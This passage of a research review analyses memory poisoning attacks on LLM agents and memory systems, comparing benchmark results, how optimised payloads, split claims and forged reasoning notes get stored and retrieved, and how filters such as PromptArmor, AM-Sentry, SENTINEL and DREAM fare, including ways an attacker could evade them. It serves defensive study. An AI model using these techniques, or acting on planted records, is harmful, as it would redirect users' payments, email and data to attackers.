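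Dash and colleagues also attribute the high rate for compaction on Hermes to its low limit of 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. Nous Research's documentation describes this limit differently, as a cap on the agent's file of notes. If a new entry would exceed the cap, the memory tool returns an error and the agent must shorten or remove entries itself. The documentation is undated and may describe a different version. It also mentions a scan that blocks entries containing known injection patterns, whereas Dash and colleagues say that agents typically check nothing between the decision to save and the write. Such a scan would be more likely to stop a command than a false fact.

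How each agent loads its memory matters even more. A planted record reaches every later session on Hermes, but on OpenClaw, according to Dash and colleagues, it reaches only sessions in which the model decides to search its memory.

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* complicates this explanation. It describes a file of long-term facts that the agent loads at the start of every session, and separate daily notes that it usually has to search. If the tested version worked this way, the result would depend on which of these held the planted record. This might explain why explicit commands, once written, changed OpenClaw's behaviour in 44.23% of cases, while no other class exceeded 14%. An order to remember something may have gone into the long-term file more often than text saved during compaction, but Dash and colleagues don't break down their results by file.

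The documentation also says that the agent periodically moves useful material from its daily notes into the long-term file. A planted note could therefore start in the daily notes, which the agent seldom searches, and later become part of every prompt. MPBench's single follow-up session would probably miss this, so OpenClaw's 17.40% may understate the risk over months of use.

### The gap with other models

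MPBench ran both agents on one model, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain with another. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two agents with three newer models. The table gives the share of its 310 cases in which the agent, using its own memory files, stored the malicious content, later acted on it, and produced the intended harmful result.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
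|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.1% | 60.0% |

The differences are small, and OpenClaw was the more vulnerable agent with MiniMax-M3. OpenClaw's rates are also far above its 5.3% in MPBench. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because some of the malicious content in MemSecBench comes in ordinary user messages, a route that Dash and colleagues exclude. In the one case that the MemSecBench paper describes in detail, the later task also asks the agent to search its memory, which removes an obstacle that OpenClaw's design creates for attackers. Still, OpenClaw's low rate in MPBench doesn't hold for every model and task.

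### Four filters for prompt injection

A filter built for prompt injection might also stop memory poisoning, since both arrive in text that the agent reads. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. PIGuard is a small classifier for detecting injections in text. DataFilter and CommandSans are designed to remove injected instructions and leave the rest of the text. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose LLM to detect and extract injected instructions, then deletes the closest matching passage from the text (*PromptArmor*, 2025).

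The researchers also retrained PIGuard and CommandSans on memory poisoning data and adapted PromptArmor to it. False positives are benign texts that a filter flags.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
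| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor did best, catching 67.67% of attacks, but that figure depends on the mix of attacks. Judging by most of the totals, 60% of the payloads were strong-signal. An attacker who knows about the filter would use only weak-signal payloads, and PromptArmor caught 42.50% of those. DataFilter flagged benign texts more than twice as often as attacks.

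When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 texts and ten of them are attacks. PromptArmor would catch about seven of the attacks and wrongly flag about 100 harmless texts. The retrained CommandSans would catch about six and wrongly flag nearly 870.

The percentages also suggest that the filters ran on only a sample of the benchmark. No whole number of texts out of 2,997 gives 45.00%, but nearly all the rates fit a sample of 300 attacks and 300 benign texts. In that sample, PromptArmor's 1% false positive rate would mean three wrongly flagged texts, and its true rate could be as high as about 3%. The gap between strong and weak signals is too large for the small sample to explain.

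Dash and colleagues ran PromptArmor on Llama-3.1-70B. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), PromptArmor's developers reported their best results with GPT-4.1, so a better model might catch more.

Retraining helped only partly. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, and CommandSans's false positives fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. But no retrained or adapted filter matched PromptArmor's original result, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural rather than a result of the choice of model or training data. The gains by PIGuard and CommandSans are some evidence against this, unless the filters merely learned to recognise the style of the test cases, which one model had written from a small set of templates.

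### Why a plausible false fact gets through

A prompt-injection filter looks for text that gives the model instructions. *PromptArmor* argues that a capable LLM can also compare a text with the user's task and detect content that doesn't belong. But a false statement about the office network can pass both checks if the task is about that network, because the statement is relevant and contains no instructions.

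Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this with plain false statements on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, an LLM invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchanges give the number as 15. With the planted exchanges making up about 1.2% of the memory, the share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

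The system checked everything with fixed rules and an LLM classifier before storing it. In a separate test, these checks had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. They stopped none of the 360 false exchanges. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the system, which would not have wanted this result.

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind wouldn't help, because nothing in the wording distinguishes a false number from a true one. A filter would already need the correct number to catch the false one. The genuine record was in the same memory, so a search for contradictions might have found the conflict, but it couldn't have shown which number was right, because the user might have deleted five playlists.

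PromptArmor's 42.50% on weak-signal payloads is consistent with this result, because many of MPBench's false statements lead to something risky, such as entering a password on an unfamiliar site. A careful reader could find that suspicious without knowing whether the statement is true, but would have no such reason to suspect a wrong number of playlists. A filter's performance on weak-signal attacks therefore depends on how harmful the planted text looks, and an attacker who only wants to mislead the user can make it look harmless.

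Dash and colleagues recommend applying the defence when the agent writes to memory, rather than to the incoming text. The check that Karunanidhi tested already ran at that point, and it failed because it still examined only the text. A check there has an advantage only if it also uses other information, such as where the text came from or what the agent is allowed to store.

An attacker can also spread a harmful claim over several records. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. They give an example with three statements: a company has two systems for releasing software, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. Each statement looks harmless alone, but an agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker.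 In their tests, checks made when a record is written to memory stopped many single harmful records but were much less reliable against claims split this way.

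## MemoryDojo and the same poison in five memory systems

MPBench, by Dash and colleagues, follows a planted record into a single later session. An assistant in daily use has many later sessions, and its memory system may store, reword or lose the record. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, follows one planted instruction through up to 59 further tasks with each of five memory systems.

### One poisoned tool result

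A trajectory in MemoryDojo is a series of sessions with one task each, and the agent keeps its memory from one session to the next. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, built from 97 tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat program Slack. In 93 trajectories, all tasks come from one domain. In an office trajectory, for example, the agent might put a family reunion in the calendar, write a packing list for Hawaii, and then delete the largest file on the drive. Another 31 trajectories mix the domains, and the last 31 repeat those mixed sequences after a long history of ordinary conversations.

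In the main tests, the researchers append the attacker's text to the output of one tool during the first task. The agent finishes the task, and the memory system processes the session as usual. The later tasks contain nothing new from the attacker. Depending on the domain, the attacker wants the agent to send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer $10 to an outside account, or send a Slack message.

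The attacker controls only that tool output, so the results don't cover an attacker who sends queries, as in MINJA, or one who can edit the store. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, so all the rates are for unprotected agents.

In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran both the agent and the LLM steps inside the memory systems. The researchers repeated part of the benchmark with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but Luna was the judge throughout. A program can check whether the agent called the payment tool, but a person or model has to judge whether an answer recommends the hotel. If Luna misreads a reworded instruction as harmless when running the agent, it may make the same mistake when judging the answer.

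### What each system stores and returns

A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores memories as notes. Each note keeps the original text of an interaction, plus keywords, tags and a short description written by an LLM. The encoder computes one embedding from all of these. When a new note arrives, the LLM may link it to similar older notes and rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions. In MemoryDojo, each session becomes one note, and a search returns up to five notes, including linked ones.

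Graphiti, the engine of the memory service Zep (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, *Zep*, 2025), also keeps the original text of each session, which it stores as an "episode". An LLM extracts entities, such as people and places, and facts that connect them. In MemoryDojo, a search returns up to ten of these facts but none of the episode's text.

Mem0 stores only the facts that an LLM extracts. In the design described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the LLM then compares each new fact with similar stored ones. It can add the new fact, update an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. MemoryDojo uses a version of this process that only adds facts, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could delete a true memory by contradicting it. A search returns up to 20 results.

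*Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines extracted facts with their context. It files information under stable headings, such as a project's timeline, and merges later updates into the same entry. Each entry also has short search cues and a link to the episode it came from, which may contain the raw text. During a search, an LLM can reword the query, follow links or stop.

These links can bring in poison that the search missed. In one run that Yang and colleagues show, Memora fetched 12 facts and seven linked episodes. The poisoned episode wasn't among the direct matches, but it reached the prompt through its link to a harmless fact.

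Letta grew out of MemGPT, in which Packer, Wooders and colleagues gave the agent a small block of notes that always stays in the prompt and larger stores that it has to search. Letta's *Agent memory & architecture* describes the current memory blocks as "always-visible". MemoryDojo combines these blocks with up to five results from each of Letta's two searches, one over past conversations and one over long-term storage.

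Because the systems return different amounts of material, MemoryDojo compares complete configurations. A different limit on search results could change the ranking.

### Results before and after optimisation

The benchmark has four main measures:

- Write success, which Yang and colleagues call "insertion success", is the share of runs in which memory holds some form of the planted text after the session where the agent read it.
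- Retrieval success is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns planted content.
- "Later-task reach" is the share of all later tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective. It measures behavioural success without requiring a successful write or retrieval.
- "Trajectory-level reach" is the share of trajectories in which this happens in at least one later task.

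The researchers first used plain payloads, then had an LLM rewrite them for each memory system. They gave the LLM a description of how the system stores and retrieves information, and after each attempt they told it whether the attack had failed at writing, retrieval or behaviour. These attempts used invented tasks with differently named tools, so that the wording wouldn't depend on MemoryDojo's own tasks. A rewrite replaced the original only if it affected more later tasks and the agent still completed about as many legitimate ones.

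The table shows results for the 93 single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna, before → after optimisation.

| System | Write success | Retrieval success | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% → 100.00% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% |
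| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% |
| Memora | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% |

The numbers before the arrows are the fairer comparison of the memory systems, because the optimised texts differ from system to system.

Mem0 is the only system that often failed to store the poison. An instruction attached to a tool result isn't an obvious fact to remember, so the LLM that extracts facts may drop it. Mem0 usually returned the poison it did store. Dividing its retrieval success by its write success gives about 93%, a rough estimate because long trajectories count for more in the retrieval rate. Mem0's protection therefore comes almost entirely from the write step and depends on the model doing the extraction. With the optimised payloads, Mem0 stored the poison in 77.42% of runs with Luna but 93.55% with GLM-5.3-Flash.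 Wang and colleagues had also got past Mem0's extraction by wording a false claim so that it couldn't be separated from the trigger.

Graphiti showed the opposite pattern, storing the poison in nearly every run but returning it for only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored episode contained the planted text word for word, but the facts returned by the search left it out. An instruction to do something in the future may not convert well into a fact connecting two entities. The full text is still in the database, though, and Graphiti links each fact to its source so that an application can quote it. A developer who added the source text to the search results could therefore expose the agent to poison that the search had previously left out.

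With Letta, optimisation mainly changed what the agent did with the poison. Once Letta had returned planted content, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in 23.59% of tasks before optimisation and 64.06% after it. The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by this conditional rate:

- before: 0.6488 × 0.2359 = 15.3%
- after: 0.7221 × 0.6406 = 46.3%

If only retrieval had improved, the result would have been 0.7221 × 0.2359, or 17.0%. The always-visible blocks may explain much of the gain. In one optimised run, Letta copied the instruction to send an email into such a block after the first session, and the block was still at the top of the retrieved memory before session 20. A model may treat a line in that position as a standing rule but the same line in an old conversation as a one-time event.

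A-MEM's high retrieval rate is partly due to the short tests. Most of the single-domain trajectories have five or ten tasks. A-MEM writes one note per session and can return five per search, so in 413 of the 709 later tasks a single search could return every note in memory, and a planted note was almost certain to be retrieved.

After optimisation, the payloads caused less immediate misbehaviour in three systems. With Graphiti, for example, the agent obeyed the payload in the session where it first read it in 23.12% of runs before optimisation and 4.30% after. Anyone who checked only that session would have found fewer problems, even though more later tasks were affected. Optimisation also lowered the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks in three systems, from 72.25% to 60.74% with A-MEM, from 69.46% to 53.67% with Letta and from 76.66% to 71.77% with Mem0. A regular user might well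 notice the drops with A-MEM and Letta.

The three other models received the payloads optimised for Luna. Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks with every model, between 0.28% and 9.31%, while A-MEM and Memora never fell below 23%. Letta varied most, from 4.94% with GPT-5.4-mini to 46.26% with Luna. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the poison for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15.09% of them. A memory system that looks safe with one model may therefore be much less safe with another.

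Immediate compliance with the planted text poorly predicted its later effects. GPT-5.4-mini followed the text immediately in 48% to 72% of runs, far more often than Luna. With Mem0, it did so in 64.52% of runs but followed the text in only 1.97% of later tasks.

### The original record and its copies

Poison can stay in the record where it arrived or spread to others. If the agent retrieves a planted instruction in session 4 and sends an email as instructed, the memory system then saves the session, including the instruction or an account of what the agent did. The agent has now written a second record that serves the attacker's aim.

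Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for the retrieval of planted content from records created in the session where the poison arrived, and "propagation" for its retrieval from any other record. They group poisoned retrievals by whether they returned only original records, only copies, or both. The table's first column of rates combines the last two groups, and again shows rates before → after optimisation.

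| System | Poisoned retrievals that include a copy | Poisoned retrievals with copies only |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 39.72% → 62.84% | 8.01% → 13.29% |
| Graphiti | 18.15% → 37.33% | 5.49% → 17.51% |
| Letta | 22.72% → 53.52% | 1.74% → 0.59% |
| Mem0 | 21.89% → 46.06% | 0.87% → 4.33% |
| Memora | 37.65% → 52.28% | 6.55% → 12.46% |

This makes cleaning up harder, because a user who finds the poisoned email and deletes the record made from it may leave copies behind. With the optimised payloads, more than half of the poisoned retrievals in A-MEM, Letta and Memora included such a copy. Deleting the original early would still help, because it could prevent further copies.

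Yang and colleagues suggest that copies also strengthen the attack, since several records with the same instruction can make it look like an established practice. Copies and obedience both rose after optimisation, but the obedience could also have produced the copies, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having obeyed. Separating these explanations would require deleting the copies in some runs and checking whether obedience falls.

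### Other domains and fifty earlier conversations

The 31 mixed trajectories each contain 5 to 60 tasks from all four domains, and the researchers ran each trajectory with all four objectives, for 124 runs per memory system. The memory systems retrieved the poison fairly often during tasks from other domains, but the agent seldom acted on it. With A-MEM, retrieval success fell from 81.97% for tasks in the objective's own domain to 66.00% for other tasks, while the share of tasks affected fell from 22.34% to 3.54%. An agent comparing rental cars has little reason to follow an instruction about bank transfers, even when that instruction is in its prompt.

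The effect also faded with time in every system except Letta, where the share of tasks affected stayed at about 15%. In the others, the share was smaller more than 30 sessions after the poison arrived than in the first ten.

The researchers then loaded 38 to 62 conversations from LongMemEval, about 48 on average, into each memory system before the first task. These were harmless chats on everyday subjects, such as which documentaries to watch. The table compares results on the same mixed task sequences, without this history to the left of each arrow and with it to the right.

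| System | Retrieval success | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0.00% | 37.90% → 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

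The chat history hardly changed how often the poison was written to memory, so the history had its effect later. In A-MEM and Memora, the agent acted on retrieved poison about as often as before, in roughly 12% of cases. The older records took up places in the search results, much as benign records did in the tests of MINJA on hospital data. Most of these chats were unrelated to the agent's later tasks. A real user's history would include notes about the same invoices and colleagues, which would probably compete more strongly with the poison.

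Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its always-visible blocks, so the poison mostly did not reach them. A separate test on the single-domain trajectories supports this. When the optimised poison arrived halfway through a trajectory instead of in the first session, the share of later tasks affected with Letta fell from 46.26% to 6.65%. An assistant of this type may be most vulnerable in its first days of use. The true rate of successful attacks may still be above zero. Even 124 independent runs without a success would be compatible with a rate of up to about 2.4% of trajectories, and these runs are not fully independent because they share only 31 task sequences.

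The timing of an attack matters less in a system that only stores and searches memories. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark for memory poisoning, includes an attack that changes the order in which experiences enter memory but not their content. This attack works only if the system builds each new state of its memory on the previous one, rather than storing every episode separately. False evidence can still enter a store of separate episodes and come back in a search.

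### From 5% of tasks to 45% of trajectories

With the conversation history in place, the agent using Memora carried out the attacker's objective in 5.32% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.16% of trajectories. The trajectory rate matters more to an attacker who wants a single bank transfer.

A simple calculation shows how a small rate per task can become a large rate per trajectory. Let p be the chance that the poison affects a given task, and n the number of later tasks. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

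P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 31 mixed trajectories have about 21 later tasks on average. With p = 0.0532 and n = 21, the chance of no harmful action is 0.9468²¹, or about 32%, so the chance of at least one is about 68%.

That is well above the observed 45.16%. Part of the gap comes from using an average length, since some trajectories have only four later tasks and one has 59. Applying the formula to each trajectory's actual length and averaging the results gives about 59%.

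The rest of the gap arises because the tasks in a trajectory share one memory, so they aren't independent. The easier the stored poison is to find, the more later tasks will retrieve it. An agent that has obeyed the poison once may also have saved a record that makes it more likely to obey again. Successful attacks therefore cluster in some trajectories. The Memora rates correspond to 138 affected tasks in 56 of the 124 runs, or about 2.5 per affected run.

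Letta's results with optimised payloads in the single-domain trajectories are an extreme case. The poison affected 46.26% of later tasks. If it had affected each task independently, about 95% of trajectories would have had at least one affected task, but only 50.54% did. If those trajectories were of average length, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in about nine out of ten of their later tasks.

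## Defences against memory poisoning and what they stop

Yang and colleagues measured memory systems without any protection. A defence can act before the agent writes a record, while the record is in storage, when the agent retrieves it, or before the agent acts on it. How well it works depends partly on whether the attacker knows about it. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues' refined warning protected Kimi K2.6 well until they adapted the attack to it. A low attack success rate is therefore a best case if the attacker didn't know about the defence.

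### Deciding what to save

Torres and colleagues built an attack on AI office assistants and a defence against it. The attack, GhostWriter, puts a false statement in an email or calendar invite. In one example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends messages meant for that colleague to the attacker.

The attacker rewrites the payload to make retrieval likely, much as Pulipaka and colleagues did, but compares it with public business emails on the same topic instead of with guessed queries. This worked even though the attacker and the agents used different encoders.

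The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, with a simulated working week already in memory. Nearly all the payloads entered memory, and agents using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash later retrieved about 94% of them. The activation rate, which the paper describes as behavioural success measured after retrieval, averaged about 60% across all models. It was lowest on ExpeL, at 28% to 63%, apparently because ExpeL's records are past action plans that the agent treats as examples rather than facts. ExpeL still obeyed an ordinary prompt injection in 92% of cases, so it wasn't safer in general.

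The defence, AM-Sentry, has an LLM judge each candidate record before the agent saves it. Its most lenient policy asks only whether the information will be useful. The middle policy has the judge score the record's origin o, trust r, type t and utility u from 0 to 1, and then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o).

The agent saves the record if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. The value of t is 1 for instructions, 0.7 for workflows, 0.5 for preferences, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for facts. The value of o is 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender.

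For the colleague's false address, V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, far below the limit. Even if the judge gives the email no trust, an essential contact detail has a U of 0.6, so the policy saves it. Under these formulas, no fact, preference or contact detail can reach a V of 0.6, whoever sent it. This helps explain why the middle policy still saved at least 71% of the payloads with GPT-5.4-mini and 70% to 84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

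The strictest policy has an LLM judge assess harm directly, using a seven-item checklist. It rejects any record that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour and scores the rest on the other items, including the source and any conflict with existing memories. A second LLM looks for signs that the payload manipulated the judge. This policy reduced write success to 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't apply the checklist reliably and saved 77% of the payloads.

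AM-Sentry can also screen records at retrieval. The judge drops those that are irrelevant to the query, contradict trusted information, or contain directives or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With this screen combined with the strictest policy, the whole attack succeeded in under 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama.

The loss in usefulness was small. On A-Mem, the scores for matching a reference answer fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. Llama lost more because its judge also rejected legitimate records. Each new record can require two extra LLM judgements, and the screen adds more work at every retrieval. The researchers wrote the test week themselves and chose the formula's weights by intuition. Their attacker didn't know about the defence, and an attacker who did could get past the middle policy by presenting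 an instruction as a fact.

### Harmless records that combine

A policy that judges records one at a time can miss a claim that an attacker has split across several records. Gao and colleagues measured this on ten models with their MemPoison benchmark. Each of its 1,227 cases uses a single false record, a split claim, or a dormant record, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the month-end report.

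The table shows behavioural success as a share of all cases, whether or not the agent stored or retrieved the records. The last column gives accuracy without poison.

| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Split claim | Dormant record | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
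| LLM judge before writing | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Filter for unusual records | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Combined defence | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the successful attacks that used single records but only 56% of those that used split claims. Ranking records by the reliability of their source hardly affected single-record attacks but prevented two thirds of the successful split-claim attacks. It probably works on split claims because they need all their pieces in the prompt, so they fail if the ranking pushes one piece out of the top k. In tests with write-time defences, split claims caused the attacker's response in 83.6% of the cases where all the pieces were retrieved together.

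Gao and colleagues also measured how much the pieces depend on each other. Let Δᵢ be the change in the agent's response when they remove record i from the prompt, and Δᵢⱼ the change when they remove both i and j. The interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose the attack needs both records, and stopping it counts as a change of 1. Removing either record stops it, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record is enough alone, like the copies that Yang and colleagues found, only removing both stops the attack, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

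For split claims, the average was 0.176, while removing the whole set reduced the match with the attacker's target by 0.478. The pieces interacted, but some probably did much of the harm alone. In the example of the company with two release systems, one of the three statements already contains the attacker's address.

Both write-time checks in the table prevented more than half of the split and dormant attacks, which supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that such checks have a structural blind spot for them. The dormant example is also an open instruction to send a financial report to an outsider, which a filter could recognise before the end of the month. However, the benchmark's attack texts were fixed in advance, so nobody reworded them to get past a particular check. The combined defence reduced accuracy by less than one point, while a standard perplexity filter reduced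 it by 33 points and barely reduced the attacks.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

An attacker can also forge notes that look like the agent's own work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, FARMA, which, like AgentPoison, assumes the attacker can write to the memory store. The attacker plants three notes stating that patient data has already passed its checks at an earlier stage, then ten more that cite the previous notes as precedent. The agent mistakes these notes for a record of its own decisions and imports new data without checking it.

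Their defence, SENTINEL, examines entries before the agent stores them. Its most important part, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signals:

- reasoning that comes from an outside source
- a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains
- many stock phrases such as "established pattern"
- a claim of perfect results over a large number of runs
- an opening typical of forged notes.

Each signal scores from 0 to 1, and the guard rejects an entry if the average is above 0.5.

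Karamchandani and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged notes. The FARMA attack succeeded in all 50 trials on a health records agent with each of three models, and the SENTINEL defence reduced this to zero. SENTINEL also cut FARMA's success rate from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to zero on a shopping agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine notes, so its true false positive rate is probably below about 1%. It uses pattern matching instead of an LLM and takes less than a millisecond per entry. Removing its Reasoning Guard layer brought FARMA's success rate back to 100%, while removing any of the other four layers made no difference.

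These results mostly show that the guard detects the attack it was built for, because the researchers took the stock phrases from FARMA's own templates. According to the paper, one of the three initial notes triggers the last three of the five signals, so it scores at most 0.6. If the attacker rewords the note to avoid one of those signals, the score falls to 0.4 and the note passes. Karamchandani and colleagues report that, in a preliminary test, the guard gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased to avoid them.

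### Provenance and separate memories

SENTINEL also labels entries by their declared source. This didn't stop FARMA, because the attacker named the agent as the source of every forged note and marked the note as verified. Such a label helps only if the attacker can't write it. *MemLineage* (2026) therefore proposes signing trust labels cryptographically and linking each memory the agent writes to the records it came from.

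The links are needed because agents summarise what they read. When an agent summarises a malicious email, it writes the summary in its own words, and *MemLineage* argues that no filter can distinguish that summary from a harmless one by content alone. If the summary is linked to the email, the system can treat it as no more trustworthy than the email.

Links could also help remove the copies that Yang and colleagues found after an agent had obeyed a planted instruction. Lin and colleagues describe a related design, Zep Agent Skills, which traces each part of a stored skill to the past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system removes from search results any skills that depend on it until they are repaired.

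A signature proves where a record came from but not that it is true. An assistant that handles email can't ignore everything from outsiders, so it also needs a rule for using a record's source. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, ranking by source reliability alone reduced overall attack success only from 62.55% to 52.42%. AM-Sentry's middle policy also considered the sender, but its formula gave the sender almost no weight when the record contained contact details. The strictest policy, which combined the source with a direct question about harm, worked much better, although the tests don't show how much the source contributed.

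Separating users' memories limits which users an attacker can reach, but it doesn't stop malicious emails. In Li and colleagues' test, complete separation stopped MINJA but also removed most of the records the agent would have retrieved for benign questions. Lin and colleagues describe two designs that keep some sharing. Collaborative Memory controls which users and agents can access which resources, with permissions that change over time. MAPLE-Guard checks a private record again when an agent moves it to shared memory, because the new readers may have a different task from the one it was written for.

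### Weakening suspicious records

Filters and labels do little for a memory that is already poisoned. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a repair method called DREAM. It gives each record a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the record's cosine similarity by this weight during retrieval. Between tasks, DREAM adds random noise to every stored embedding, scores how well each record withstands it, and reduces the weights of records with low scores:

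λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c), w_new = w · e^(−λ).

Here s is the suspicion accumulated against the record and c reflects its past usefulness. Both range from 0 to 1. For the health records agent, λ₀ is 0.4 and k is 10. A record with maximum suspicion and no history of usefulness gets λ = 0.4 × 11 = 4.4, so one update multiplies its weight by about 0.012. In the invoice example from the first section, the planted record's score would drop from 0.96 to 0.01, far below the benign record's 0.80.

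Liu and colleagues tested DREAM against AgentPoison and MINJA and compared it with A-MemGuard, a defence that acts at retrieval. The table shows their results with GPT-5.4-mini. Attack success is the share of all attack queries that achieved the attacker's aim, and accuracy is measured on benign queries.

| Attack and dataset | Success, no defence | Success, DREAM | Success, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM | Accuracy, A-MemGuard |
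|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100.00% | 2.14% | 65.24% | 70.83% | 85.03% | 73.85% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100.00% | 0.00% | 12.12% | 54.55% | 62.34% | 53.94% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.00% | 0.00% | 7.00% | 26.20% | 61.20% | 47.00% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.71% | 1.60% | 14.44% | 69.52% | 77.01% | 58.29% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 44.24% | 49.09% | 42.42% |
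| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.80% | 12.00% | 68.57% | 28.50% | 58.40% | 20.38% |

DREAM also used less computation than A-MemGuard. It took 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens to answer ten queries, while A-MemGuard took about 380 seconds and 75,000 tokens. DREAM's figures may leave out the noise tests it runs between tasks. DREAM wasn't always more accurate, however. With another retriever, REALM, accuracy on StrategyQA during the AgentPoison attack was 36.50% with DREAM and 46.55% with A-MemGuard.

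The results are impressive, but the paper's explanation for them doesn't hold up. Let a be the cosine similarity between a record's noisy and original embeddings, and g the similarity between the noisy embedding and the average of all stored embeddings. The score is

R = a + sigmoid((a − g) / 0.05) + e^(2(a − 1)),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A low R makes a record suspicious. Liu and colleagues call the third term semantic coherence, but it contains only a, so it can't reveal anything about a record that the first term doesn't. If all embeddings have length 1, the distribution of a is also the same for every record, because the noise is equally strong in all directions.

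That leaves the second term to separate good records from bad ones. It rises as g falls, so records far from the average get a higher score. AgentPoison deliberately puts its records far from the benign ones, so by this formula they should look less suspicious than benign records. The measured effect might come instead from differences in embedding length, or from feedback on which records proved useful.

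The tests of DREAM's separate terms are also puzzling. On eICU, AgentPoison succeeded in 3.74% of cases when DREAM used only the first term and in 2.14% when it used only the second, but in 77.00% when it used both without the third. Combining two terms that each work alone shouldn't disable the defence. Until someone explains this or replicates the results, they are weaker evidence than they appear in the table.

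DREAM may also suppress useful memories. It flags records that score more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, each pass flags about a fifth of all records, most of them benign in a lightly poisoned memory. DREAM halves a record's suspicion each time the record passes a later test, which should limit the damage.

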